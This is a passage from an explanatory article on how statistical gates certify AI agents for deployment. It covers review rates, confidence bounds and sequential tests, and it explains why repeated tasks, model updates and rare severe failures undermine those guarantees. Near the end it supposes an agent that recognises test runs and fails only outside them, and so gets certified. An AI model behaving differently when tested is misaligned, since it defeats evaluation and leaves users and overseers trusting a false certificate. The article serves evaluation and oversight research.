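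A pass should give a hospital only limited reassurance, because the target of 0.76 is barely above the 75.7% that the best agents achieved with no review. If clinicians are right 90% of the time, reviewing every case would give a reliability of 0.90, and no agent did that well on the cases it handled without review. A gate that used the clinicians' own performance as its baseline would therefore have rejected every system that skipped any review. The study is better evidence of how much reliability an organisation gives up to save clinicians' time.

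The results also depend on how accurate reviewers are assumed to be and how success is defined. GPT-5.6-Luna qualifies only if reviewers are right at least 89% of the time. When Chatrath and colleagues lowered the assumed rate to 80% and chose new thresholds, nine of the 16 systems could qualify only by sending every case to review. When success also required the agent to follow proper procedure, the average share of cases sent to review across all targets rose from 53% to 70%.

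The published bounds treat the share of cases sent to review as fixed, although it varies from sample to sample according to the paper's method. This makes little difference here, because accepted and reviewed cases have fairly similar success rates. Each bound also applies to a single system, with no correction for testing 16 systems.

### Choosing which answers may skip review

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) avoids the assumption about reviewers by bounding only the error rate among answers that nobody reviews. One AI component proposes an answer and another scores it. If the score is too low, the first component can revise the answer. A release rule consists of a score threshold and a maximum number of attempts, and any task without a passing answer goes to an expert.

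Neither setting can guarantee quality by itself. Raising the threshold always reduces the number of answers released, but it can change which answer passes first, so the error rate may go up. Experts therefore judge the answers that candidate rules would release on pilot tasks. If a rule would have released R of these answers and B of them were wrong, the test computes the probability of B or fewer errors if the true error rate were the highest tolerable one. A small enough probability is evidence that the rule's error rate is tolerable. This is the Clopper–Pearson calculation used as a test.

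Because the method tests many rules on the same data, it divides the permitted error among them. With a 5% tolerance and δ = 0.05, a single rule tested alone can be approved after 59 released answers without an error. With five thresholds and up to four attempts, 112 error-free answers are enough to approve a rule that allows all four attempts. The method then picks the approved rule with the highest estimated share of tasks automated, or sends everything to experts if it can approve none.

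Cho and Sun prove that the number of expert judgements needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the tolerance. They also prove that no method can improve on this dependence, even with unlimited unreviewed runs of the AI, because such runs do not show which answers are wrong.

In a test on questions about financial reports, the average share of held-out tasks automated rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as judgements accumulated, with an error rate of around 1.2% among released answers. Experts still had to handle about three-quarters of the tasks. Simple rules based on consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% error tolerance or automated at most 1.3% of tasks.

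### Bare pass rates and inconclusive verdicts

Some proposed gates use no confidence bound. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) describe a gate that certifies agents for regulated industries. An agent that passes at least 95% of its test scenarios gets approval, one that passes between 80% and 95% needs a human to authorise it, and the gate blocks the rest. They have not yet tested this gate. Their pilot study generated scenarios in sets of 30. On a set of that size, an agent with a true pass rate of 90% would have an 18% chance of approval.

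Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, adds a third verdict. The method computes a 95% Wilson interval, an approximate two-sided confidence interval for the pass rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required level and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive". With a required pass rate of 95%, the gates compare as follows:

| Record | Bare pass rate | Exact 95% lower bound | Three-verdict gate |
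|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | Needs authorisation | 0.64, reject | Fail |
| 29 of 30 | Approve | 0.85, reject | Inconclusive |
| 59 of 59 | Approve | 0.950, deploy | Inconclusive |
| 100 of 100 | Approve | 0.970, deploy | Pass |

With the third verdict, unlike a plain rejection, an engineer can distinguish an agent that needs work (24 successes in 30 runs) from one that needs more testing (29 in 30). When there are no failures, the Wilson gate is a little stricter than the exact one, requiring 73 runs rather than 59, because its interval is two-sided.

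Adding test runs until an agent passes can invalidate the result. In Bhardwaj's example, the required pass rate is 85% and the observed rate is 90%. The result is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and a pass after 200. As with any ordinary bound, the pass is valid only if the tester chose 200 runs at the outset.

A *sequential probability ratio test* compares, after every run, how likely the record is under two pass rates, say 90% and 80%, and stops when the evidence for either is strong enough. With a 5% chance of failing an agent whose rate is 90% and a 10% chance of passing one whose rate is 80%, the standard formulas give an average of about 54 runs in either case, roughly half what a fixed test needs. (The paper prints 52 and 34.) A pass does not certify a rate of 90%, because the test limits the chance of passing an agent at 80%, and an agent at 85% could pass much more often.

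### What breaks the binomial guarantee

All these calculations treat the runs as independent draws from the work the agent will do after deployment. Repeating the same tasks can violate this assumption. Suppose an agent always fails on a tenth of all tasks and always succeeds on the others. A tester who picks ten tasks at random and runs each 30 times has a 35% chance of picking no bad ones and seeing 300 clean runs. The formula would then put the failure rate below 1%, but ten tasks can only show that it is below 25.9%. Bhardwaj's pass rate describes repeated runs of a single scenario, so it measures how consistent the agent is on that scenario and is weak evidence about its performance on others. Chatrath and colleagues recommend grouping repeated runs by task and cases by patient or customer.

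An update to the underlying model can also make old test results irrelevant. Bhardwaj describes a hypothetical support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider changes the model without notice. The certificate that Tuan and Sanyal propose applies only to one combination of code, model and rule set, so any change invalidates it. Each update therefore requires retesting, which reintroduces the multiple-testing problem. Once developers fix the failures they saw, they can no longer treat those test cases as held out, so an organisation that updates its agent every week needs a steady supply of new ones.

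The tasks may also be unrepresentative. In the hospital audit, the agents were right in 86% of the cases where they answered "yes" but 34% of those they called medically ambiguous. The same agent would do worse at a hospital with more ambiguous cases, which is a form of environment shift. Scenarios written by a language model are even further from real work. In the pilot by Tuan and Sanyal, the best method of generating them covered only 48% of a checklist of 125 regulatory requirements, and a pass rate on those scenarios doesn't measure how the agent handles the rest.

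An average success rate can hide rare but severe harm. Tuan and Sanyal report that an agent on trial at a Vietnamese bank handled 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The bank is legally liable for each missed match, which a success rate of 27 in 29 does not reflect. Severe failures can be counted separately, but showing that they happen less than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without one. Vincent and colleagues offer a bound on the entire distribution of scores, so users can examine the worst runs as well as the average. With 50 runs, however, a standard bound of this kind adds 17 percentage points to the observed share of runs below any given score.

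Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Recognition invalidates a bound only if it changes the model's behaviour, because the test runs then come from a different policy from the one users will get. Suppose an agent recognises 95% of test runs and never fails in those, but fails 10% of the time in the other test runs and in every kind of real use. Its failure rate in testing is 0.5%, so it has a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without failure and being certified as having a failure rate below 1%. More test runs of the same kind would lower the certified rate, but the agent would still fail in 10% of real use.

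Testers can reduce this risk by drawing test cases from real work and running the agent alongside the people who still make the decisions. The agent then sees the same inputs as in deployment, though it may still notice that its actions have no effect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists monitoring during use and incident investigation alongside pre-deployment audits. Expert checks on a random sample of the agent's real work would give the most direct evidence, because the binomial bound then applies to the behaviour users encounter.
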